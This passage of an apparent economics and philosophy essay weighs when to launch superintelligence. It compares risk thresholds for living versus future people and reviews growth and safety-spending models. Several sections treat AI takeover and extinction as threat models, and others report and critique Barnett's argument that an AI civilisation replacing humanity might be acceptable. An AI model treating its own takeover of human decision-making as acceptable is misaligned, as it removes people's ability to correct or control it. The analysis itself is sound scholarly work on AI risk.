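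S(t) = e^(−μ·t)·(1 − p0·e^(−r·t)).

The first factor is the chance of lasting until the launch, and the second is the chance of surviving it.

Waiting one more year lowers the launch risk by about r·P. It also exposes humanity to a further chance μ of destruction, though this matters only if the launch would have succeeded, which has probability 1 − P. The gain and the loss are equal when r·P = μ·(1 − P), so the risk threshold is

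P* = μ/(μ + r).

The wait is again (1/r)·ln(p0/P*). In the main example, launching today carries a 50 per cent risk, and research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year. If μ is 0.1 per cent a year, the threshold is about 2 per cent and the best wait is 64 years. Humanity would then have a 92 per cent chance of survival, compared with 50 per cent if it launched today. If μ is 1 per cent a year, the threshold rises to 16 per cent, the best wait falls to 22 years, and the chance of survival falls to 67 per cent.

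The table gives the best wait and the launch risk at that date for other rates of progress.

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Only the living count | Future people count, μ = 0.1% | Future people count, μ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None, 50% | 170 years, 9% | 3 months, 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years, 32% | 64 years, 1.9% | 22 years, 16% |
| 10% | 9.4 years, 19% | 38 years, 0.9% | 17 years, 9% |
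| 50% | 3.9 years, 3.4% | 8.4 years, 0.1% | 5.1 years, 1.4% |

Binder's 2021 model leads to the same rule. Binder calls the danger of launching a transition risk and the danger of waiting a state risk, because waiting means remaining in a vulnerable state. If the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and the launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year, then under this rule the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to about 1 per cent.

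Binder also points out that if the background hazard never falls below some minimum, humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the system is. Waiting for ever would make extinction certain, so any chance of success is better. If safety research had stopped for good, an immediate launch would be best under the formula even at a risk of 99 per cent. In that one case, counting future people justifies more risk than counting only the living, which justifies a risk of at most 97 per cent. But this result assumes that the centuries humanity might have before a catastrophe have no value, and that people could never find another way to make themselves safe.

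Binder also concludes that sharing a safety technique could make extinction more likely. If the technique lowers the launch risk to a level that a selfish developer would accept but that is still too high for humanity as a whole, the developer might launch straight away. This worry is only partly right, because in the main example a developer who cared only about living people would launch at a 32 per cent risk anyway, after a few more years of research. The technique makes things worse only if someone might have used those years to stop the launch or persuade the developer to wait longer.

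### Humanity as the patient

The two risk thresholds have almost the same form. When only the living count, the threshold is (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), where m0 and m1 are a person's yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. When future people also count, the threshold depends on humanity's yearly risk of extinction instead of a person's yearly risk of death. The extinction risk is much lower, so humanity can wait longer.

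The new formula has no counterpart to m1 because it assumes that a successful launch makes humanity permanently safe. If a yearly hazard μ1 remained afterwards, and life were otherwise no better, the threshold would be (μ − μ1)/(μ + r). For example, halving the hazard from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent would give a threshold of about 1 per cent and a wait of 77 years.

The two dates would be the same in the main example if μ were about 2.4 per cent a year, close to the average person's yearly risk of dying in Bostrom's model. Humanity would then have a 9 per cent chance of surviving a century without superintelligence. Few people are that pessimistic about the other dangers, so counting future generations nearly always makes the best launch date later.

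With μ at 0.1 per cent, the two ways of counting agree when the launch risk is above 32 per cent, because both favour waiting, and when it is below about 2 per cent, because both favour a launch. They disagree about everything in between. In the example, the risk takes 55 years to fall from one threshold to the other. (With the more realistic death rates used earlier, the best date for the living is 17 years away, at a risk of 21 per cent, and the gap is 47 years.)

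Many published estimates of the danger fall in the disputed range. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) lists figures of 18 and 5 per cent from two older expert surveys, and an estimate of 10 per cent for this century from the philosopher Toby Ord. These are forecasts of the risk from AI whenever it arrives, not estimates for a launch on a particular date. But if the risk at launch were close to these figures, the decision could depend entirely on whether future generations count.

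The best launch date for people alive today is much worse for future generations, and vice versa. Launching after 8.8 years instead of 64 would lower humanity's chance of survival from 92 per cent to 68. Waiting 64 years would reduce the average remaining life of people alive today from 774 years to 312, and only about one in five of them would live to see the launch, or about one in seven with realistic death rates.

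The impersonal calculation allows some flexibility in the launch date, because any launch between 40 and 100 years from now gives a survival chance of about 90 per cent or more. The living would much prefer a launch in 40 years to one in 64, because the earlier launch would give them an average of 507 years. But someone who takes Bostrom's billion-year future seriously would not give up two percentage points of survival to give the living that benefit.

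### Slow to harbour as well

The difference is also large in Bostrom's model of a pause after the system exists. If the risk is 50 per cent today and the system arrives in five years, the best pause for the living is 1.3 years. If future people count, the best pause under the same schedule of safety progress is about 66 years when μ is 0.1 per cent and five and a half years when μ is 1 per cent.

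Someone who counts future generations has little reason to accept Bostrom's advice to build the system quickly. In his schedule, research removes 5 per cent of the risk each year before the system exists, but only 2 per cent a year late in a long pause. Five years of early research removes as much risk as about 13 years of that late research. Skipping the early work would make the total wait longer, unless developers could sustain the rapid progress they make at the start of the pause.

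### Dangers that superintelligence might prevent

These long waits depend on a low background hazard, so the strongest impersonal argument for speed is that other technologies may be very dangerous.

McAleese estimates that a launch in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers this by about one percentage point. For the risks humanity would face while waiting, McAleese uses figures from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, total about 1 in 10,000 a century. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage are each about 1 in 1,000. Adding natural pandemics brings the total to about 0.003 per cent a year, some 300 times smaller than the yearly reduction in risk from research. If these were the only dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years for superintelligence with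 little risk.

Among the risks from new technologies, Ord puts engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century and two categories of other human-made dangers at 1 in 30 and 1 in 50. If the three are independent, the total is about 8 per cent. Spread evenly over the century, this is 0.09 per cent a year, close to the 0.1 per cent in the main example, and the best wait would still be about 66 years.

McAleese concludes that humanity should speed up AI if each year without it adds more than about one percentage point to the other risks. The break-even point is higher at first, while the launch risk is high. If a launch now has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that chance falls by one percentage point a year, the risk of other catastrophes would have to exceed 2 per cent a year to justify launching at once, because half of those catastrophes would destroy a world that the launch would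 have destroyed anyway. If the risk of other catastrophes is below 1 per cent a year, the best plan is to wait the full 50 years until the launch risk has gone.

But the danger may come mostly from one invention, which an earlier superintelligence might help people handle. McAleese considers this reason for building superintelligence first, but warns that doing so leaves less time for safety research. Suppose, in the main example, that a technology with an 8 per cent risk of destroying humanity will arrive in 20 years. Launching superintelligence just before then would carry an 18 per cent risk. It would be better to face the new technology and launch much later, when the launch risk is close to zero. Launching first is better only if the other technology is about as dangerous as the launch. Slowing the dangerous technology directly would be better still, if governments could manage it.

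These estimates are all rough, and AI itself could raise the background hazard. Bostrom warns that a pause would leave the world exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI systems, which more advanced AI might have helped to control. If weaker AI made biological weapons easy to produce, a hazard of 1 per cent a year would not be absurd, and the best wait would be nearer 22 years than 64.

### Growing out of danger

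In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give a more general argument for faster technological progress. They start from the idea that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", the period between gaining the power to destroy itself and learning to control that power. If so, getting through it quickly might be safer.

In their basic model, the yearly hazard δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Adding up the hazard over all future time gives the total risk X, and the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X). The total can also be added up over levels of technology:

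X = ∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA.

Each level of technology adds to the total hazard its yearly hazard multiplied by the years humanity spends there. If the dangerous levels carry a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and take a century to cross, the risk of extinction on the way is 9.5 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, the crossing takes 50 years and the risk is 4.9 per cent. People living through the faster growth might see the yearly risk rise sooner and think that growth was making them less safe, even though it had lowered the total risk.

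If progress stopped in this model, humanity would face the same hazard every year until it was destroyed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through nuclear standoffs and the other dangers of the past century again.

The argument works only if technology eventually makes the world very safe. The basic model gives no reason to expect this, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can give up some consumption to lower the risk. As a society gets richer, people value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so the government gives up more consumption for safety. The yearly hazard may then rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In a December 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the growth rate with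 the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high.

The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned whether the dangerous period will end. According to *Summary*, an online digest of one of his papers, he considers Aschenbrenner's solo 2020 version of this model the best argument that it will. But that version linked the danger to how much people consume, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their 2024 model avoids this problem because its hazard depends directly on technology.

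Another objection seems harder to answer. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the earlier version, a commenter quotes Carl Shulman's complaint that the paper treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. Because governments and companies compete, a country, however rich, that is willing to pay for safety if everyone else does may still take a dangerous risk to stay ahead of a rival.

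Even if the model is right about growth in general, it gives only weak support for launching superintelligence sooner, because it assumes that every technology speeds up together, including those that make people safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what can go wrong when safety doesn't keep pace. The hazard is A multiplied by a safety factor of (1 + t)^(−2), which improves with time regardless of how fast technology grows. Humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving for ever if A grows as the square root of 1 + t, but no chance if A grows as (1 + t)^1.5. The timing models in the earlier sections are closer to this example, since research lowers the launch risk by a certain share each year and an earlier launch leaves fewer years for research.

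A launch is also a transition risk rather than a state risk. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as one example. They model the hazard from such risks as proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, each new experiment has the same risk whenever it happens, so hurrying doesn't directly change the total risk. If ζ is more than 1, running many experiments close together is more dangerous than spacing them out. Wealth and better policy might still make faster growth safer, so the overall effect is ambiguous.

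### A pause that never ends

The timing formula can also include the danger that a pause becomes permanent. Let b be the yearly chance that a pause turns into a permanent ban. It has the same effect as the background hazard, so the threshold becomes

P* = (μ + b)/(μ + b + r).

With μ at 0.1 per cent and b at 1 per cent, the threshold in the main example rises from 2 to 18 per cent and the best wait drops from 64 years to 20. A fairly small yearly chance of getting stuck can remove most of the difference between the two ways of counting.

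This calculation treats every permanent ban as a complete loss, which is probably too pessimistic. Also, if the main risk is that announcing a pause will make AI politically unacceptable, ending the pause early would not undo that harm. The chance of a permanent ban is then a reason not to start a pause, but not a reason to keep it short.

### Views that do not add up welfare

The results so far assume that the value of the future is the total of everyone's welfare. Some impersonal views reject this. *Average utilitarianism*, for example, ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, so a larger population is not better in itself.

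*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) illustrates the difference between total and average utilitarianism with 10 billion people who each have a welfare of 1. We could either raise everyone to 2 or create any number of new people with a welfare of 1.5. Total utilitarianism favours creating the new people if there are enough of them. Average utilitarianism favours helping the existing people no matter how many new people we could create, because adding people at 1.5 can never bring the average up to 2.

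But the average also includes people and animals whom the choice does not affect, such as those who lived in the past. Suppose there are a trillion of them, with an average welfare of 0.5. Raising the 10 billion people to 2 increases the average only slightly, to 0.515. Creating 100 billion people at 1.5 instead would increase it to 0.595, so the average view now favours the larger population too.

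Tarsney and Thomas prove that this happens generally. As the unaffected population grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with a view on which each new life adds its welfare minus a fixed amount, the average welfare of that population. They argue that the real unaffected population is large enough to make avoiding extinction substantially more important on the average view. If future people were worse off than the unaffected population's average, the average view would count against survival.

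An average utilitarian might favour a long wait for superintelligence even without this result. If success gave all later generations much better lives than people have had so far, it would raise the average for everyone who ever lives, and the people who died during a delay would barely affect that average.

### If AI outlives humanity

So far, the assumption has been that a fatal launch would leave the future empty. Matthew Barnett, who has written on AI forecasting, argues that this assumption may be wrong and that the usual utilitarian case for delaying AI depends on it.

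An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would end civilisation on Earth, but an AI that killed everyone might build its own civilisation, spread through space and create vast numbers of minds. If those minds could fare well or badly, an impartial utilitarian should count their welfare equally with that of humans. Barnett compares AI replacing humanity to the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next, in which everyone alive also dies. He agrees that it would be terrible for the people killed, but he thinks that treating it as the loss of nearly all future value shows a preference for the human species, which utilitarians are supposed to reject.

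The timing formula shows how much depends on the value of such a future. Let v be its value compared with the future that a successful launch would bring, so that v is 0 if the AI's future is worthless and 1 if the two are equally good. A fatal launch then loses only a share 1 − v of what humanity could have had, and the threshold becomes

P* = μ/((1 − v)·(μ + r)).

The table uses the main example, with μ at 0.1 per cent.

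| Value of the AI's future, compared with success | Risk threshold | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as success would be good | 1% | 77 years |
| Worthless | 2% | 64 years |
| Half as good | 4% | 50 years |
| 90% as good | 19% | 19 years |
| 95% as good | 38% | 5 years |
| Equally good | None: launch at any risk | None |

Placing a high value on AI successors is therefore not enough to justify a hasty launch. Even if their future were half as good as ours could be, the best wait would shorten only from 64 years to 50. An immediate launch would be best only if their future were at least 96 per cent as good as ours could be.

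If the two futures were equally good, counting future generations would favour a launch even if it were certain to kill everyone alive. Waiting would not improve the long-term future and would risk a catastrophe that left no successors. Counting the living would favour delay, since a launch at 50 per cent risk is too dangerous for them, so the usual disagreement between the two counts would be reversed.

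### Would the successors' lives be good?

Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could favour delay if AI systems would not be conscious. A civilisation without consciousness might be rich and inventive but contain nobody who could enjoy it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) mentions Bostrom's name for such a world, a "Disneyland with no children". Barnett replies that many people who worry about AI risk are functionalists, who think consciousness depends on what a system computes rather than what it is made of. They have no obvious reason to deny that AI systems could be conscious. This is a fair reply to functionalists, but it shows only that conscious AI is possible. Many of them would want to know much more about a particular system before treating it as conscious.

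A conscious AI might also have no interest in making lives go well. McAleese, following Bostrom, explains that an AI can be highly intelligent and still have a pointless goal, such as counting the digits of pi. It would gather resources for that goal and create other minds only if they were useful to it. Barnett thinks nobody has shown that the goals of future AI systems would be worse than human goals by utilitarian standards. He thinks they might even be better, and he would suspend judgement because we know so little.

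Suspending judgement does not justify treating the two futures as equal, however. If the AI's future is equally likely to be worthless or as good as ours, its expected value is half of ours, and the best wait is 50 years. For the expected values to be equal, any chance that the AI's future would be worthless must be balanced by an equal chance that it would be twice as good as ours. People who succeed in controlling superintelligence could also at least make welfare one of its aims, which seems a reason to expect more from their future. They might not use that ability well, so the value of the human future is uncertain too.

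The charge of favouring our own species also fits some arguments for delay better than others. Bostrom's estimate of 10^38 lives consists entirely of minds running on computers. A successful launch could lead to a future populated mostly by digital people, and someone could prefer it to an AI takeover without caring what anyone is made of. (In 2026, Bostrom left digital minds with moral status out of his timing models, as one of several subjects he considered important but harder to handle.)

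Other critics reject the impartial standard. In an online discussion of Barnett's argument, one said he valued the continuation of human civilisation over an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Another argued that we should judge the future by human values, because we have no other values to judge it by, and that our descendants are much more likely to share them than an AI is. Barnett asked whose values these were, since people disagree, and suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how partial the argument sounds. He also pointed out that real AI systems learn from human writing, so their values would not be arbitrary.

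That last reply is somewhat persuasive, but an AI can learn about human values from text without adopting them. The critics can also reasonably care about human civilisation for its own sake, but as Barnett says, this is a further moral commitment that does not follow from counting everyone's welfare equally.

To test how much people care about the species, Barnett imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive has a hundred wonderful years and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens take over the world. In the other, everyone has two terrible years and dies in pain, and a new set of humans replaces them. He suspects most people would choose the first, and they probably would. But the living also have far better lives in that future, so the choice cannot show how little people care about the species. A fairer test would keep the lives of the living the same in both futures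 and change only who came after them.

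## What growth models say about acceptable risk and safety spending

The calculations so far have counted either the people alive now or everyone who might ever live. Economists who study growth rarely choose openly between the two. They usually imagine a planner, a government that tries to maximize total welfare, and write one formula for what it should do. The formula contains a discount rate and often a rate of population growth, and much of the answer to who counts is implicit in those two numbers.

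### How much risk is worth taking to get richer

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma* (revised for a journal as *The AI Dilemma*, 2024), works out what risk of extinction such a planner should accept in return for faster growth. He assumes that AI would make consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent a year in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year the AI runs, it has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, a figure he made up for illustration. The planner decides how many years to run it. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

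The decision depends on how much people value a year of life compared with a year's consumption. If u(c) is the welfare a person gets in a year from consuming c, that ratio is

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c).

Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today, who value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000. If the yearly chance of extinction is δ, running the AI for another year is as bad as losing a share δ·v of consumption. It also raises consumption by a share g. The planner should keep going until the two are equal, which happens when

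v(c) = g/δ.

With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, the planner should stop when v reaches 10. At today's value of 6, the risk from a year of AI is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, while growth adds 10 per cent, so AI is worth starting. But v rises as people get richer, because they value extra consumption less and staying alive more.

How fast it rises depends on the shape of u. Jones uses a standard curve,

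u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where γ is the curvature. (Bostrom's curvature applied to the length of a life, while this one applies to consumption within a year.) When γ is 1, the curve becomes ū + log c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, and the risk over those years adds up to 33 per cent. When γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling, and v reaches 10 after consumption has grown by only 57 per cent. The planner should run the AI for four and a half years and accept a total risk of 4 per cent. When γ is 3, the risk worth taking is 2 per cent.

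These results are sensitive to the assumed risk. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, the first year of AI would bring a loss of 12 per cent and a gain of 10 per cent, so the planner should never switch it on, whatever the curvature.

Counting future people doesn't change how much risk is acceptable in this model. Each of them would be richer if the AI worked, and none of them would live if it failed, so their number multiplies the gain and the loss equally and cancels out. The discount rate also cancels out. A planner who counted a thousand generations would therefore take the same one-in-three gamble as one who counted only the living.

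### One formula for two counts

In his second model, Jones makes the danger a single risk at the moment people adopt the AI, and lets it lower mortality as well as speed up growth. People are born at a yearly rate b and die at a yearly rate m, and total welfare is

U = ∫ e^(−ρ·t)·N0·e^((b−m)·t)·u(c(t)) dt.

A newborn counts as much as anyone else alive in the same year, so this is an impersonal view with discounting. Because each birth offsets a death, the weight of later years falls at the rate ρ − b + m.

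Jones sets ρ − b at 1 per cent and m at 1 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. He does not need to separate ρ from b, because only the difference matters. If the birth rate b is 1 per cent, the planner counts everyone and discounts at 2 per cent a year. Setting b to zero leaves out everyone not yet born, so the same numbers also describe a planner who counts only the living, discounts at 1 per cent and would accept exactly the same risks.

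The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction worth taking, if the alternative is never to use the AI.

| Curvature | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

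With a utility curvature of 2 or 3, welfare has a ceiling and people are already fairly close to it, so even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk. Halving mortality raises the acceptable risk much more, because each extra year of life adds a full year of welfare, while extra consumption adds less the more people already have.

If we ignore growth altogether, the formula for halved mortality is

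1 − (0.01 + 0.005)/(0.01 + 0.01) = 25%.

This is Bostrom's test for launching now or never, with a discount rate added. It explains why the cutoffs stay above 25 per cent no matter how sharply extra consumption loses its value. With Bostrom's mortality figures, the same formula gives 69 per cent. If discounting is also removed, it gives 97 per cent, which matches Bostrom's result. So Jones's cutoffs are lower than Bostrom's mainly because Jones expects less from medicine and discounts later years, not because he counts more people.

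Jones also points out that his planner treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's risk is the same in both cases. Many people would reject this equivalence, and anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is worse would want lower cutoffs.

### Why caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk

A planner who discounts less accepts less risk if AI does not improve medicine, but can accept more if it does. With infinite consumption and a curvature of 3, lowering ρ − b from 1 per cent to −0.45 per cent cuts the acceptable risk from 2.6 to 0.9 per cent if mortality is unchanged. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 27 to 91 per cent.

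The reason is the population term. Suppose the planner doesn't discount and the birth rate is 0.45 per cent. Without AI, people die at 1 per cent a year, so the population shrinks by 0.55 per cent a year and future life totals about 182 years for each person alive today. With AI medicine, mortality is 0.5 per cent, so the population shrinks by only 0.05 per cent a year and the total is 2,000 years. The medicine makes the future 11 times larger, so giving it up for ever would lose ten elevenths of it, or 91 per cent. An earlier calculation gave 90 per cent for the same reason, because superintelligence made the future ten times larger.

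Jones recognises that this result might depend on a constant birth rate, and gives another example, in which the same number of people are born each year. In that case, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population in the long run, and a planner who does not discount should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent.

A later version of the model has separate discount rates for a person's own later years and for later generations. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an online summary and extension of Jones's work, Houlden (2024) explains that if people discount their own later years at 1 per cent, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years makes each life worth a third more, and the acceptable risk is about 25 per cent. The acceptable risk stays the same even if the planner gives later generations full weight, because every generation would gain by the same proportion from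 the medicine and every generation would be lost in an extinction.

All three figures assume that longer lives mean more life in total, which could easily be false. If only a fixed number of people can be alive at once, someone who lives for 200 years takes the place of two people who would have lived for 100. On the impersonal view, the medicine then adds nothing in itself, and only the gain in consumption counts. With a curvature of 2, infinite consumption would be worth a risk of 7 per cent at a discount rate of 2 per cent, but only 0.7 per cent at a rate of 0.1 per cent. People alive now would still gain from the medicine, so the two ways of counting would again give different results.

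The high cutoffs also apply only to a choice between using AI now and never using it. Jones says it may be better to delay until the risk is lower, and that his calculations apply once the risk cannot be reduced further.

### Pausing in a growth model

Houlden adds the option of waiting. He first allows for ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year when the AI is off, which Jones's first model left out. With nearly logarithmic welfare, this cuts the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. If welfare has a curvature of 2 or 3, the planner should no longer use the AI at all, because people will get richer without it.

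He then lets the planner pause before switching on a more powerful AI, which would raise growth to 30 per cent a year. The yearly risk of running it starts at 1 per cent and falls by about 10 per cent for each year of pause. In his first results, a pause was worthwhile only if extra consumption kept much of its value or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported that his code had found a local optimum instead of the best overall answer, and that the corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed.

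A rough calculation from his assumptions gives the length of such a pause. With a curvature of 2 and a discount rate of 2 per cent, the best plan is to pause for about 14 years and then run the AI for six, at a total extinction risk of about 1.5 per cent. Without a pause, the planner would run the AI for less than two and a half years, at a total risk of 2.4 per cent, and would get much less growth. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, the best pause is between five and six years.

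These pauses are not directly comparable with Bostrom's. Houlden assumes a constant population, so someone equally well off replaces whoever dies during the pause, and the only loss from waiting is some years of higher consumption. A person who counts only the living would see the deaths as the main loss.

### Certain extinction at a later date

A launch might also go well at first and kill everyone much later. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study a takeover in which AI systems make the important decisions and people can no longer interfere. Growth would rise from 1.75 per cent a year to between 5 and 40 per cent. In one set of calculations, they assume that extinction is certain to follow on a known date and work out how distant that date must be for a planner to accept the takeover.

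With growth of 30 per cent, a discount rate of 3 per cent and a curvature of 1.5, the planner would accept extinction only if it were at least 196 years away. With logarithmic welfare, 42 years is enough. The discount rate matters just as much. Lowering it to 1 per cent a year, with curvature still at 1.5, raises the minimum to 613 years. At a rate of zero, the planner would refuse any date, because an endless future is worth infinitely more than a finite one.

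Population affects the planner's choices only through the effective discount rate. A planner who ignores the number of people and discounts at 3 per cent makes the same choices as one who counts everybody, discounts at 4 per cent and expects the population to grow by 1 per cent a year.

Equivalently, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 0.28 per cent. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28 per cent of the value of the future, so losing all of it is as bad as a 0.28 per cent chance of losing everything today.

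Jones's cutoffs are far higher, mostly because of one assumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against a subsistence level at which life is worth nothing. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, so welfare is already within half a per cent of the maximum their curve allows. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. If we change only this value to Jones's, the acceptable date moves from 196 years to about 63, and the acceptable immediate risk rises from 0.28 to 16 per cent. Surveys and wage data support something like Jones's figure, so 196 years is probably much too cautious for the planner Growiec and Prettner describe.

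### What children can and cannot insure against

Discount rates usually allow for the chance of dying before enjoying a benefit. Growiec and Prettner (2025) show in *The Paradox of Doom* that this allowance depends on who is discounting. Suppose that each year a person has a chance m of dying of ordinary causes and humanity has a chance M of going extinct.

A person who cares only about their own life sees no difference between the two risks, M and m. They will be alive next year with probability (1 − M)·(1 − m), and they discount the future accordingly.

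The head of a family line also cares about descendants' welfare as much as their own. If births replace deaths, the line stays the same size, and someone in it will enjoy next year's consumption as long as humanity survives. The discount factor is then just 1 − M. Having children protects the family's future against any one member's death, because parents and children rarely die at the same time, but not against extinction, which kills them all together. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare has the same long-run discount rate as the family.

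The paper also includes a "selfish gene" case, which falls in between because a child carries only about half of a parent's genes. The table shows the yearly discount rates for a stable population with ordinary mortality of 1 per cent, assuming that a child carries exactly half.

| Whose future | Extinction risk of 0.1% a year | Extinction risk of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | 1.1% | 2.0% |
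| Selfish gene | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Family line, or planner in the long run | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A tenfold rise in the extinction risk less than doubles the individual's discount rate but multiplies the family's by ten. The result is the paradox of the title, that people who come to believe extinction is likely should care less about the distant future, because it may never arrive, and so have less reason to invest in protecting it. A stable family line can expect another 1,000 years if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, and permanently lowering that risk by 0.05 percentage points would add 1,000 more. If the risk is 1 per cent, the same reduction adds only about five years.

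The argument fits dangers that recur every year much better than the launch of superintelligence. When the danger is a single event, cutting the risk from 50 to 49 per cent saves as much of the future as cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent. Growiec and Prettner themselves make an exception for measures that people believe would lower the risk of extinction, and AI safety research is supposed to be such a measure.

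### How much the living should spend on safety

Safety can be worth paying for even if future people don't count. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will develop AI and calculates how much people should spend, purely for their own sake, on making it safer.

He relies on the *value of a statistical life*, which governments use to decide whether safety measures are worth their cost. It is based on what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Researchers estimate it by asking people directly, or by looking at what they pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs.

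If a life is valued at $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent and led Americans to give up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in lost activity, though he does not suggest that this was the right amount.

The right amount also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, a person with income y spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x. Everyone dies with probability δ(x), and otherwise people enjoy the remainder of their lives, which is worth V. If β is the discount for the wait, they should choose x to maximise

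u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V.

Another dollar of spending loses u′(c) in consumption and gains −δ′(x)·β·V in survival. At the best level the two are equal. Multiplying both by x and dividing by u′(c)·c gives

s/(1 − s) = η·δ·[β·V/(u′(c)·c)],

where s is the share of GDP that goes to safety and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The term in brackets is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at 180, since $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. With a risk of 1 per cent and an η of only 0.01,

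0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018,

so people should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

In his baseline case, Jones assumes that the risk is 1 per cent over ten years, that safety spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. He thinks all three inputs are on the low side. With these inputs, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent.

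Nobody knows how effective safety spending is, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations. They covered risks from zero to 2 per cent, values of life from $5 million to $15 million, and spending that ranged from useless to highly effective. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In 33.1 per cent of runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. If the risk were 0.1 per cent and the baseline's other values stayed the same, the best amount would also be zero.

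A third of runs is a large share, so it is reasonable to doubt whether any spending is worthwhile. But these simulations exclude the higher risks that worry most of the writers in this debate. When Jones allows risks of up to 10 per cent, average optimal spending rises to 20.7 per cent of GDP, and optimal spending is zero in fewer than 13 per cent of runs.

If people today also value the lives of a future population as large as their own, optimal safety spending in the baseline case rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. Spending rises less than proportionally with the number of lives at stake, because people have already bought the most effective safety measures and each further cut in consumption hurts them more. With a future population a thousand times as large as today's, optimal spending in the same model exceeds 80 per cent of GDP.

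Growiec and Prettner get similar numbers without assuming such a large population. With logarithmic welfare, growth of 30 per cent and a discount rate of 1 to 5 per cent, their planner would permanently give up well over half of all consumption to avoid a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, it would give up 87.5 per cent. This is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing that fast makes up the whole cut in about seven years. If growth is slower, people should give up less.

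### The $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley make a similar case about the American government in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the rules it already applies to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use published estimates of the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate that an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade.

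They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, this would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, a deliberately low value, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 per cent for ten years. About 80 per cent of the discounted benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth more than it costs even if only they are counted.

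The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by saying the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours, which restates the assumption without giving much evidence for it. They do leave a margin, since a reduction of 0.08 points would justify the cost even if only the benefits to people alive today counted. They also think 0.5 points is a better estimate, and with less cautious assumptions about the value of life and the discount rate, the benefits come to 20 times the cost.

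Most of the package would go to preventing pandemics, and only up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. By their method, the benefits to living Americans would cover that $10 billion if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000.

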